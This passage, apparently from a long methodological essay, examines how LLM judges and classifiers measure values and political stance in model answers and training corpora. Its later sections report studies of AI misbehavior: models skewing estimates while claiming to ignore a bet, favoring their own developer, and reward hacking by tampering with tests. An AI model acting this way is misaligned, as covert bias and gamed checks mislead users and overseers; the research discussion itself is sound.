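### Two questions about the same answer

Suppose a user asks whether to keep lighting candles every Friday, as their mother did, or go out with friends. We could ask a judge either of the questions in the table.

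| Assistant's answer | "Which values appear?" | "Which values does the assistant support, and against what?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep the custom. Your friends can wait." | Tradition, pleasure | Tradition over pleasure |
| "Go out. You don't owe a custom your Fridays." | Tradition, pleasure | Pleasure over tradition |
| "Some people find such customs grounding, and others feel tied down." | Tradition, pleasure | None |
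| "Light the candles early, then go out." | Tradition, pleasure | Both, with no ranking |

All four answers get the same labels on the first question. "Against what" matters because most answers speak well of most values. Without it, the first and last answers would both count as support for tradition, although only the first favors tradition at the expense of something else.

A better prompt would split the second question into parts. For each value, the judge could label whether the answer discusses it, which side the assistant takes in its own voice, which competing value the assistant ranks lower, and which words show this. The prompt also needs separate options for answers that take no side, off-topic answers, and refusals.

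### The prompts behind 3,307 values

Huang and colleagues started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. They used a model to remove the mainly factual ones, which left 308,210. For privacy, no person read these conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the values, so a Claude model was judging conversations Claude models had taken part in.

Under the extraction prompt, the judge lists the values that the assistant's messages "actively express or demonstrate". It looks for cases where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps achieve them, promotes values through its own choices, brings in new considerations, or redirects a request. These criteria measure something much closer to endorsement than to the mere presence of a value. The first criterion is the weak point because it treats helping as a sign of endorsing. An assistant that drafts a prayer has helped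 a religious user, whatever its own position on religion.

Huang and colleagues guarded against this in two other prompts. The prompt for users' values excludes plain requests for information and value-laden text that users paste in but did not write. A variant for values the assistant explicitly states excludes factual help, edits of other people's text, and writing that is only as value-laden as the request requires. The main prompt has none of these exclusions.

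In one of their published examples, a user has the assistant shorten product titles for plastic chilis and fake mousse cups. The judge lists helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence when given the main prompt, but returns "none" when given the stated-values prompt. In the full data, helpfulness appears in 23.4% of conversations with the main prompt, while intellectual honesty, a prominent stated value, appears in only 2.6%. The researchers deliberately kept ordinary service values because these make up much of Claude's behavior.

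The judge also labeled how the assistant responded to the user's values.

| Response to the user's values | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No values from the user | 35.7% |

According to this table, users expressed values in 64.3% of conversations when the model judged them with the response prompt. With the prompt for users' values, the same model found them in only 45.1% of the same conversations. The response prompt includes values that users "strongly imply" and the other prompt doesn't, which presumably explains most of the 19-point gap.

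The response label describes the assistant's stance toward everything the user values, taken together. If a user wants fair treatment for a sister and revenge on a brother, the assistant may support the first and oppose the second, but the judge still has to choose one label.

There is good evidence that the extracted values aren't just topics. If the judge listed every value that came up, a user's value would appear among Claude's values about as often when Claude resisted it as when Claude supported it. Instead, it appeared there in 20.1% of supportive conversations but only 1.2% of strongly resistant ones. When users wanted deception, the judge tended to list "honesty" or "ethical integrity" for Claude. The judge is therefore less likely to list a mere topic as Claude's value when Claude openly opposes something than when it neutrally explains a subject or writes what the user asked for.

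### What the reviewers checked

Huang and colleagues report that the extracted values matched human judgment in 98.8% of cases, or 79 of 80 conversations. Users had submitted these conversations as feedback, and six reviewers checked them. The reviewers first thought of the values they would have listed, then checked whether the judge had covered these well and whether its written reasoning made sense without inferring too much or too little.

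Suppose the assistant gives a neutral history of the harvest procession and the judge lists "tradition" and "clarity". A reviewer who also thought of tradition would find the list complete. The check for inferring too much could catch the mistake, but only if the reviewer already distinguished discussing tradition from supporting it. An unsure reviewer might also accept the judge's reasoning, so a label that only named the topic could easily have passed. The 98.8% shows that the lists looked sensible to readers, but not that Claude supported each value on them.

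The sample was also small, so one failure in 80 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. If 5% of conversations asked for prayers, campaign posts and similar texts, the reviewers would have seen about four such conversations. Huang and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers agreed with one another, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

Values in the Wild also covers the problem of text written on request. If Claude writes prayers for a user, "religious devotion" guides the output and so meets the paper's definition of a value, but the researchers doubt that Claude can be said to hold it. They found that the response label was too often "strong support" when users had asked for persuasive text, such as social media posts. Reviewers accepted the response label in 90.0% of cases, the lowest rate for any of the value features.

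What users ask for affects comparisons between models. Claude 3 Opus showed strong support in 43.8% of its conversations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 27.8%, and the researchers describe Opus as more "values-laden". But academic papers and fiction were the two most common tasks for Opus and made up about a third of the total. Within creative writing, Opus still showed strong support more often, at 58.7% compared with 40.2% in the main sample. In software development, it did so slightly less often, at 10.2% compared with 12.5%. The difference may be real, but it appears in the kind of task where the assistant's values are hardest to separate from the content the user requested.

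### Values named after their subject

Some free-form value labels include a topic. Huang and colleagues report that "historical accuracy" was strongly associated with analyzing controversial historical events. An assistant that checks its facts about a battle gets this label, but one that checks a recipe just as carefully would get "accuracy" or "precision". Part of the association therefore holds by definition. The same is true of "patient autonomy" in medicine and "responsible gambling" in conversations about betting.

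The association has an adjusted residual of 24.55, where anything above 4.33 counts as significant. The residual compares O, the number of times a label and a task occur together, with E, the number expected if they were unrelated:

residual = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − share of the label) × (1 − share of the task))

In a hypothetical set of 300,000 conversations, 3,000 are about controversial history and 1,500 have the label "historical accuracy". If the topic and the label were unrelated, about 15 conversations would have both. If 110 had both, the residual would be about 24.7, close to the published figure, even though 96% of the history conversations would lack the label. A large residual is strong evidence of a link, but it doesn't show that the value was common in those conversations or that Claude ranked it above anything else.

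One check would be to remove the subject from the labels, so that "historical accuracy" becomes "accuracy", and see whether the label is still more common in answers about history than in other answers. Cases where values conflict would be more informative. If a user wants a town brochure to leave out the unflattering half of a battle and Claude insists on including it, Claude has put accuracy ahead of local pride, which is much stronger evidence of what it values than a careful answer to a neutral question.

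### A value as an average stance

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's value on a topic as the probabilities that its answers support, oppose or are neutral towards that topic, averaged over many questions and answers. If a judge gives one answer 0.6, 0 and 0.4 and another 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the model's value is 0.4 support, 0.25 opposition and 0.35 neutrality. Subtracting opposition from support gives an average T of +0.15. As with communities, keeping all three numbers is better because T alone can't distinguish division from indifference.

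The study used 550 questions on 11 topics, adapted from questions that people in 75 countries had asked chatbots. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged each answer's stance towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with the judge on 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93.38% of 25,000 answers.

However, both judges received the same topic names, so their agreement can't reveal a badly chosen target. "Abortion" is a reasonable target, but "family and relationship values" gives no clear position to support or oppose. An answer that praises traditional marriage and one that praises unmarried couples could both count as supporting it.

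The researchers' own results suggest this happened. In one experiment, they trained models on pairs of opposed answers, with one side marked as preferred. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The table shows how this training changed the judge's labels for Llama-3-3B, a small open model.

| Topic name given to the judge | Side the training preferred | Change in support | Change in opposition |
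|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Supports abortion | +0.84 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Opposes abortion | −0.05 | +0.90 |
| Family and relationship values | Inclusive, non-traditional families | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| Family and relationship values | Traditional families | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Racism | Supports racism | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Racism | Opposes racism | +0.18 | +0.15 |

For abortion, the labels moved in the direction of the training. For family values, "support" rose by about the same amount whichever kind of family the training favored, as it did with the other small model, Qwen3-4B. Training against racism raised "supports racism" slightly more than "opposes racism". The most likely explanation is that the judge counted some answers in favor of fighting racism as support for the topic, though the training may also have worked poorly there. Either way, the rows for family values and racism should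 not be treated as measures of the models' values.

The main findings mostly concern clearer topics such as abortion and immigration, and are more convincing. Models acquired most of their stances early in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which they learn to imitate example answers. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, raised its neutrality on immigration by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, instead raised its support for immigration by 0.15. Later training on two standard sets of preferred and rejected answers changed little, because the answers in each pair usually had similar stances. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with opposite stances, training on them with DPO shifted the models substantially.

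### Describing a political position and taking it

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published evaluations of political bias that use a language model as a judge. The evaluations differ in how they handle the distinction between describing a position and endorsing it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) checks each answer for whether it endorses a political view or only discusses it. The prompts cover 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers for five kinds of bias. The first, "personal political expression", is presenting an opinion as the model's own instead of attributing it to others. "The border wall is cruel" would count, but "Critics call the border wall cruel" would not. The second, asymmetric coverage, applies to an answer that attributes every view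 but reports only one side. The other three are dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, and refusing without a good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The highest scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity, scored above zero, so it is hard to say how much bias a score of 0.1 represents. The scores for the separate kinds of bias are more useful because they show that the models erred mostly by stating opinions, covering one side or amplifying the user's view.

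Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares two answers from the same model to requests from opposite sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. A one-sided essay isn't evidence of the model's position, because the user asked for one, but a difference between the two essays is, such as three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. The grader decides whether one answer is better, and the pair counts as even-handed if both are similarly helpful. In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which documents the method, the grader assesses compliance independently of whether the model seems to agree with what it wrote.

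Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of 1,350 pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Newer models have replaced all of these, and Anthropic now runs such evaluations before each launch.

The even-handedness score, including Llama's 66%, doesn't show which side got the better essays. A model that warmly agreed with whoever was asking could also get a perfect score. OpenAI's measure would detect this, because amplifying the user's view is one of its five kinds of bias. But paired requests are better for persuasive writing, where there is no neutral answer to compare with, so the two designs work best together.

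### Answers that decline

A model may name a value only as a reason for not helping. The refusal "Out of respect for all traditions, I can't write a joke about the procession" mentions tradition, but it shows at most that the model ranks avoiding offense above this request. It hardly shows that the model would advise anyone to keep a tradition, and it doesn't show that the model opposes humor or the user's other values.

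Huang and colleagues tell the judge to count refusals as strong resistance to the user's values, even if the assistant declines only once. This label doesn't separate disagreement from caution. The judge also seems to apply the rule unevenly. In one of their examples, a user demands a text saying that currency trading is forbidden in Islam, and the assistant declines, saying it can't take a position, and describes both views. The judge labeled this "neutral acknowledgment", which fits the answer better than the label the instructions call for.

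Bhatia and colleagues count refusals as neutral. They classified 500 neutral examples from WildChat and found that 62% were refusal-style responses and 38% were balanced discussions. Since they judged 72.3% of the WildChat examples to be neutral, about 45% of the examples they judged were refusals and 27% were balanced. A model trained on such data may learn to avoid a subject rather than discuss it fairly.

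Merging the two can also hide a difference in stance:

| | Refuses | Balanced | Supports immigration | Support among all answers | Support among answers that engage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30% | 60% |
| Model B | 0 | 70 | 30 | 30% | 30% |

Both invented models have the same value under Bhatia and colleagues' definition, 0.3 support and 0.7 neutral, but model A takes a side twice as often as the other when it engages. Studies should report the refusal rate separately from the stance of the remaining answers. The judge in *Poli-Bias* separates the two by marking each answer as a full refusal, a partial refusal or no refusal, and by noting whether the answer rejects the premise. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which measures political bias in model answers, adds the label "unrelated" to agree, disagree and neutral, so that off-topic answers don't count as neutral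 either.

Evasive answers are harder to classify than open refusals. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed. Claude graded such pairs as uneven. Researchers need to tell the judge how to grade these answers, because capable models grade them differently.

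### Values that act without being mentioned

All the judges described so far look for values in the text, but a value can also influence an answer that never discusses it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a bet depended on the estimate. In one version, an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and any other estimate would send it to a bad one. The other version swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model's estimates should send money to the good cause about half the time.

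With p as the share of estimates on the good side, averaged over both versions, they computed

bias = 2 × (p − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning 90% of their estimates landed on the good side. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16. An answer of "36 million" contains no values, so R is zero and R × T is zero too. No judge could find the influence by reading that one answer. Researchers can find it only by changing the detail that should not matter and comparing the answers.

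Reading the model's reasoning only sometimes helps. Qwen3.6 often wrote that it was aiming for the good cause. Claude models tended to insist that they were ignoring the bet while revising their estimates until the estimates favored the good cause. A judge that extracted values from the Claude models' reasoning would probably list "honesty" and "accuracy".

The effect also appeared in ordinary questions. When a user was considering an investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic. Some of this difference could be legitimate, since a model might reasonably take the question to be about that company. That explanation is weaker for a second test, in which the user showed the model a critical tweet that tagged one company and asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI with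 language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favored Anthropic. GPT models showed no preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

In a third test, users deciding between two jobs asked for research on how much interesting work matters, and a judge scored how strongly the summaries favored leaving their current job. On average, Claude models described the literature as more favorable to leaving when the new job was at Anthropic than when the user already worked there. This use of a judge suits value research because it can detect a shift in the average even when each summary might look balanced to a reader.

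These tests don't identify the value with certainty. The giraffe estimates were about as biased, or more so, when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 meters naked, which suggests that the bias reflects a general preference for sparing people trouble as well as moral concern. A model without bias may also have no preference about the outcome. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of companies.

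### Whether a judge's own views affect its labels

If a model's values can shift its estimates, they might also shift its labels. The clearest evidence on political labels comes from *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024). The study took an experiment in which human coders labeled statements on immigration policy that came with the name of a party, and repeated it with language models. Like the human coders, the models labeled statements differently depending on the party named. The models are old by now, and the result doesn't prove that a judge favors a party, because the name may lead it to assume that the statement reflects the party's usual position.

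Betley and colleagues found a similar effect when they had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labeled with the names of different models. Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labeled Claude Opus 3 than to those labeled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The agents graded quality, so the size of the effect on stance labels is unknown.

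The simplest precaution is to remove names. *Poli-Bias* hid the names of countries from its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and the scores changed little. A second judge from another developer, GLM-4.7, produced consistent rankings of the models. The paper also avoided using Claude to grade Claude models. Huang and colleagues could not hide that the assistant was Claude, because its style often identifies it, and they warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behavior.

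High agreement between judges is weaker evidence of reliability when most items get the same grade. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs when grading even-handedness, while human graders in a similar task agreed on 85%. The two models' Cohen's kappa of 0.55 implies that they would have agreed on about 82% of pairs by chance, because most pairs were even-handed.

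The direction of the errors also matters. Suppose a judge correctly labels 94% of 1,000 neutral answers on immigration. If its 60 errors are split evenly between "support" (+1) and "oppose" (−1), the average stance stays at zero. If all 60 are labeled "support" because the judge treats that position as the default, the average becomes +0.06, and a second judge with the same bias would agree. Researchers could detect this bias by checking the judge against labels from people who disagree about the issue and reporting errors separately for each side.

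## Training corpora

Labeling errors that favor one side can do more damage in a training corpus than in a set of model answers. Few documents in a corpus concern any one value, and those that do may be split almost evenly between the two sides, so the errors can reverse the conclusion.

To turn document scores into a claim about a corpus, an auditor draws a sample, finds the documents relevant to a value, labels the stance of each and adds up the labels. If S documents support the value and O oppose it, a common summary is

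net stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 to +1 and ignores neutral documents.

### How a classifier can reverse the result

Suppose a sample contains 5,000 documents about tradition, of which 1,500 support it, 2,500 oppose it and 1,000 are neutral. Excluding the neutral documents, the true net stance is (1,500 − 2,500)/4,000 = −0.25. A classifier labels 20% of the opposing documents and 30% of the neutral ones as support, and 5% of the supporting ones as opposition.

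| True stance | Documents | Labeled support | Labeled oppose | Labeled neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 1,500 | 1,425 | 75 | 0 |
| Oppose | 2,500 | 500 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| Total | 5,000 | 2,225 | 2,075 | 700 |

The auditor reports a net stance of 150/4,300, or +0.03, and concludes that the corpus slightly favors tradition. Yet the classifier labels 82.5% of the documents correctly, which would be considered respectable in most papers.

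The direction of the errors caused this more than their number did, since one-sided errors can push the result past zero. A second classifier might mislabel 14% of supporting documents as opposing, 14% of opposing documents as supporting, and split 30% of the neutral documents evenly between the two sides. It would be about as accurate, at 82.8%, but would report 1,790 supporting documents and 2,510 opposing ones. The result would be −0.17, because balanced errors pull it towards zero.

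A larger sample doesn't correct the classifier's errors. With 4,300 documents labeled as taking a side, random sampling adds an uncertainty of about ±0.03. A hundred times as many documents would reduce that to ±0.003, but the estimate would still center on +0.03 instead of the correct value, −0.25. An auditor needs hand-labeled documents to estimate the classifier's errors and correct for them.

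Comparing two corpora with the same classifier doesn't cancel the error either. Suppose a second corpus has the same 1,500 supporting and 2,500 opposing documents but 4,000 neutral ones, because it includes more encyclopedia articles. The classifier would label 3,125 documents as supporting and 2,075 as opposing, for a net stance of +0.20. The second corpus would appear more supportive of tradition than the first, although the true net stance of both is −0.25.

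The auditor also has to choose whether to count documents or words. Counting documents gives a short comment the same weight as a book, but a language model trains on every word of both. If 1,500 supporting documents averaged 1,500 words each and 2,500 opposing documents averaged 600, the corpus would contain 2.25 million words of support and 1.5 million of opposition. Its net stance would be −0.25 by documents and +0.20 by words, even if every document were classified correctly.

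### When few documents concern the value

So far the example assumes the auditor has found exactly the right 5,000 documents. Suppose they came from a sample of a million, and the relevance step also let through 1% of the other 995,000. The stance classifier labels 10% of those 9,950 irrelevant documents as support and 2% as opposition. This adds 995 support labels and 199 opposition labels, raising the reported net stance from +0.03 to +0.17.

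### Political stances in open training data

*What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) audits the data behind models whose training data is public, since most developers disclose little about theirs. The revised version covers two pretraining and two post-training datasets for OLMo 3, and the pretraining data of two older models, Falcon 2 and Pythia.

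The team worked with samples because classifying 100,000 documents took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and the main pretraining set of the earlier OLMo 2 takes up 22.4 terabytes. They used reservoir sampling, in which a program fills a list with the first N documents, then adds each later document, the i-th, with probability N/i, replacing a random one already on the list. This gives every document the same chance of selection in a single pass through the data.

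The first classifier combines two language models and labels each document left, right or neutral. By its labels, the pretraining sets contain between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio is 4.47 in the DPO data and 6.29 in the supervised fine-tuning data. These post-training sets contain less politics, though, with 2.46% of documents leaning left or right, compared with 5.4% in pretraining.

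High ratios like these can depend on very few documents. In the first version of the paper, the classifier found 2,863 left-leaning and 242 right-leaning documents among 193,447 from OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, a ratio of 11.8. If it had missed another 242 right-leaning documents, or 0.13% of the sample, the true ratio would be 5.9.

The left and right labels also mix stance with topic. The team tested the classifier on news articles whose annotators were told to consider partisan language, political alignment and the issues an article covers, since some issues get more attention from one side. An article about affordable housing could therefore look left-leaning partly because of its subject. In the fine-tuning data, one common topic among the political documents has "request", "assistant", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful" among its top words. Some of these documents may show assistants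 declining to write something offensive, which is not usually considered a political position.

Ceron and colleagues point out that they may have underestimated the share of left-leaning documents. On the news articles, one of the two language models identified 73% of the right-leaning texts but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, and it labeled most of the rest neutral.

They also checked the imbalance without the classifier, by counting documents from news outlets known to lean left or right. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matching documents in three pretraining sets. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list lean left. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, the left-leaning share would still have been 79%.

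### From leaning to stance

The second classifier is better suited to an audit of values. It labels a document's stance towards eight policy issues, including environmental protection, restrictive migration policy, and law and order. Its prompt covers first whether the text discusses the issue and then whether it takes a position, and includes the instruction that "a merely related topic does not count". But the prompt doesn't cover whose position the text expresses, so a news report that quotes a senator at length could be labeled as taking the senator's side.

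To test this classifier, two annotators labeled 200 pretraining documents for all eight issues. Their average kappa was 0.655, and the more experienced annotator settled the disagreements. The classifier's average F1 was 0.81, compared with about 0.30 for always choosing the most common label.

That is a good score, but the test set has few of the documents that matter most, those that take a side. Of the 1,600 human labels, 1,280 are neutral, and each issue has only 8 to 28 documents that oppose the policy and 11 to 40 that support it. If the classifier misread two of eight opposing documents, its measured error rate on them would be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%. An auditor can't use an error rate that uncertain to correct a corpus estimate.

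Qwen3.6-27B, one of the two models the team tested for this task, had an average recall of 0.88 and an average precision of 0.77. Because so many documents were neutral, the model most likely lost precision by labeling some of them as taking a side, as in the worked example. The averages don't show whether these mistakes favored support or opposition.

A simple calculation shows which results could survive such errors. If M is the larger of the two counts and m the smaller, the net stance reaches zero when the share of the M labels that belong on the other side is

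(M − m) / 2M

The table applies this to the counts for OLMo 2's main pretraining data, a sample of 299,915 documents.

| Issue | Support | Oppose | Net stance | Share of majority labels that would have to switch sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | +0.60 | 38% |
| Open foreign policy | 859 | 534 | +0.23 | 19% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 413 | 588 | −0.17 | 15% |
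| Law and order | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 | 13% |

The sign is safe for environmental protection and for the four issues not shown, where at least a third of the majority labels would have to be wrong to reverse it. For law and order, 13% would be enough, and Qwen3.6-27B also had its lowest precision, 0.69, on this issue. Mistakes in the minority labels would partly offset those in the majority labels, so the sign may well be right, but the data don't establish it.

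In the migration row, the classifier labeled only 1,001 documents, or 0.33% of the sample, as taking a side. If it had wrongly assigned a position to one in a thousand of the documents that took none, about 300 of those 1,001 labels would be mistakes.

### What a correlation over eight issues can support

Ceron and colleagues then measured the models' own stances on the same eight issues and compared them with the data.

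| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 (pretraining) | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 (late pretraining) | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
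| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, but eight points, particularly these eight, can't establish that the documents about an issue predict a model's stance on it. Supporting the policy is the left-leaning position on four of the issues and the right-leaning position on the other four. If the data and the model both lean left, four points land in one corner of the graph and four in the opposite corner, which produces a high correlation regardless of the pattern within each group.

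A hypothetical model that took the left-leaning side of every issue with the same strength would have no issue-specific opinions. Based on the published counts for four pretraining sets, its stances would still correlate with the data at 0.90 to 0.96, as high as those of most of the real models.

The correlations also don't link a model specifically to its own training data. The stances in the four pretraining sets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2 would probably match OLMo 3's data about as well as its own.

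The correlations also don't validate the stance classifier, because a correlation stays the same if one adds a constant to every data stance or multiplies them all by a positive number. If the classifier's errors raised the net stance on every issue by 0.3, the signs for law and order and for migration would flip in the table of counts, but the correlation would not change.

The data and the models lean the same way overall, including models trained on separately assembled data. They may also match on individual issues, since the stance on law and order is the weakest in most of the datasets and most of the models. A test with 50 issues, reported separately for left-leaning and right-leaning policies, would show whether the match goes further. It would not show that the data caused the models' stances, as the researchers acknowledge. Testing that requires changing the data and training the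 model again.

### Changing what a corpus says about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for one topic, the behavior of AI systems. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied only the text about AI.

For one model, they removed such text with a blocklist. It excluded any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", or a pair of terms such as "robot" with "dangerous" or "kills". The list flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. Like the value lexicons, it matches words and can't distinguish what a document discusses from what it endorses. It flagged, for example, a report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI and an essay on kinds of AI that ethical developers should avoid.

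For other models, the team left the web text in and added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training data. They started from 2,671 test questions, each giving an AI in a difficult situation a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as reporting a security flaw or exploiting it. For each question, language models wrote thousands of news articles, research papers, stories and other texts in which an AI faces a similar choice. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

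The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The team generated no documents for the 1,503 held-out questions. The last column gives results on the original questions after ordinary post-training, with a prompt telling the model it is helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in the training data | Original questions | Held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
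| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Removed by the blocklist | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Web text plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| The same, added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Web text plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| The same, added only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that depictions of bad behavior are harmful, because guessing would give 50% and scores on the held-out questions did not rise. The result from documents added at the end of training is much stronger evidence, since 74% is well above chance and the effect also appears on the held-out questions. The drop from 45% to 9% is also convincing, although the documents closely resemble the test. Stories about kindly AIs in unrelated settings had little effect. The team had the resources for only one training run per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due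 to random variation in training.

After post-training, the model that had read about misaligned AIs throughout did better (21%) than the one trained on ordinary web text (34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in later training. If so, an auditor can't assume that more bad examples in the pretraining data mean a worse final model.

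### Depicting a behavior and approving of it

Both synthetic sets are about AIs in the same kinds of situations, so a topic score would hardly distinguish them. Yet one produced a rate of 51% and the other 9%. The amount of discussion therefore can't explain the difference, and an auditor who measured only relevance would have missed the cause.

The experiment varied what the AI does but did not specify whether the writer approves of it, so the result does not establish that endorsement is what matters. The AI's behavior and the writer's approval can vary independently, as four sentences about an assistant's honesty show.

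| Sentence | What the AI does | Writer's stance towards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant reported its error, as it should have." | Honest | +1 |
| "The assistant reported its error, which was foolish." | Honest | −1 |
| "The assistant hid its error, and that was a betrayal." | Dishonest | +1 |
| "The assistant hid its error, and that was clever." | Dishonest | −1 |

A corpus full of sentences like the third would get a perfect endorsement score for honesty, but every AI in it would be dishonest. Training on this corpus should make a model more honest if the model learns mainly what the writers approve of, and less honest if it learns mainly how AIs behave.

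The blocklist result slightly favors the second possibility. Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% when the blocklist removed writing about misaligned AI. Much of that writing presumably warns against misaligned AI, as in safety research or films about murderous computers, so removing it should have increased misaligned choices if models absorbed the disapproval. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody labeled the removed documents for approval and the blocklist also removed a lot of technical writing about machine learning.

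### Documents for and against reward hacking

A 2025 experiment at Anthropic controlled the topic more tightly. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues further trained pretrained models on one of two sets of synthetic documents. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task, for example by tampering with the test that grades a program. The "pro" documents describe Claude as always reward hacking when it gets the chance, while the "anti" documents say it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it, and they use related words about equally often.

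The team then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat.

| | Before | After "anti" documents | After "pro" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Reward hacking, Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Reasoning about reward, Claude Haiku | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

The documents in the first two rows moved behavior in opposite directions. A word list would have given the two sets nearly the same score and predicted the same effect. But one of the other models showed no increase after the "pro" documents, and another showed no decrease after the "anti" ones.

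In the last two rows, by contrast, models trained on either set reasoned more about how to get a high reward, though the increase was much larger after the "pro" documents. Hu and colleagues think the "anti" documents had this effect because some of them present following the user's intent as the best way to maximize reward, which still treats reward as the goal. Documents written to discourage a behavior can therefore spread a related idea.

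Despite their labels, the "pro" and "anti" documents differed mostly in their claims of fact, not in approval. The instructions for generating them included "Claude will NEVER reward hack" and its opposite, along with claims about whether hacking is worthwhile. A document written in a tone of alarm would still belong to the "pro" set if it said that Claude always cheats. The results therefore support the same conclusion as the AI stories, that models pick up what a text says AIs like them do.

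These effects also faded after realistic post-training. The increases in test tampering disappeared, and most of the remaining differences were small. The experiment used far more text on one subject, in a more concentrated form, than a model would normally see.

### When the text rejects its own claims

Besides disapproving of something, a writer can reject it by saying that it is false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether such a warning keeps a model trained on fabricated facts from believing them. Some of the training documents opened with a statement that they were synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. When asked about such documents, the models easily recognized that the content was untrue, but training on the documents still made them more likely to believe it. The warnings weakened this effect only for the most outlandish facts.

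If values worked the same way, rebuttals in a corpus would not fully cancel an equal number of endorsements. Sentence E, which quotes a man's defense of old customs and calls him wrong, might still move a model slightly toward his view. But believing a claim is different from adopting a value, and an ordinary rebuttal gives reasons, whereas these warnings only stated that the text was false. *Believe It or Not* gives reason to doubt that a corpus's net stance predicts what a model will learn, but it doesn't show how large the error would be.

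To settle the matter, researchers would need to expand all four kinds of sentence about the assistant's error into sets of documents with the same subjects, lengths and formats. They would train one copy of a model on each set, or ideally several, and compare how honest the copies are. The difference in honesty between copies trained on honest AIs and those trained on dishonest AIs would measure the effect of depiction, and the difference between copies trained on approving and disapproving writers would measure the effect of stance. The same design would work for tradition, with people who keep or drop old customs. Until such results exist, an auditor should count separately the documents that discuss a value, those that take each side, and those that show someone acting on it or against it.

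## Tests that expose the confusion

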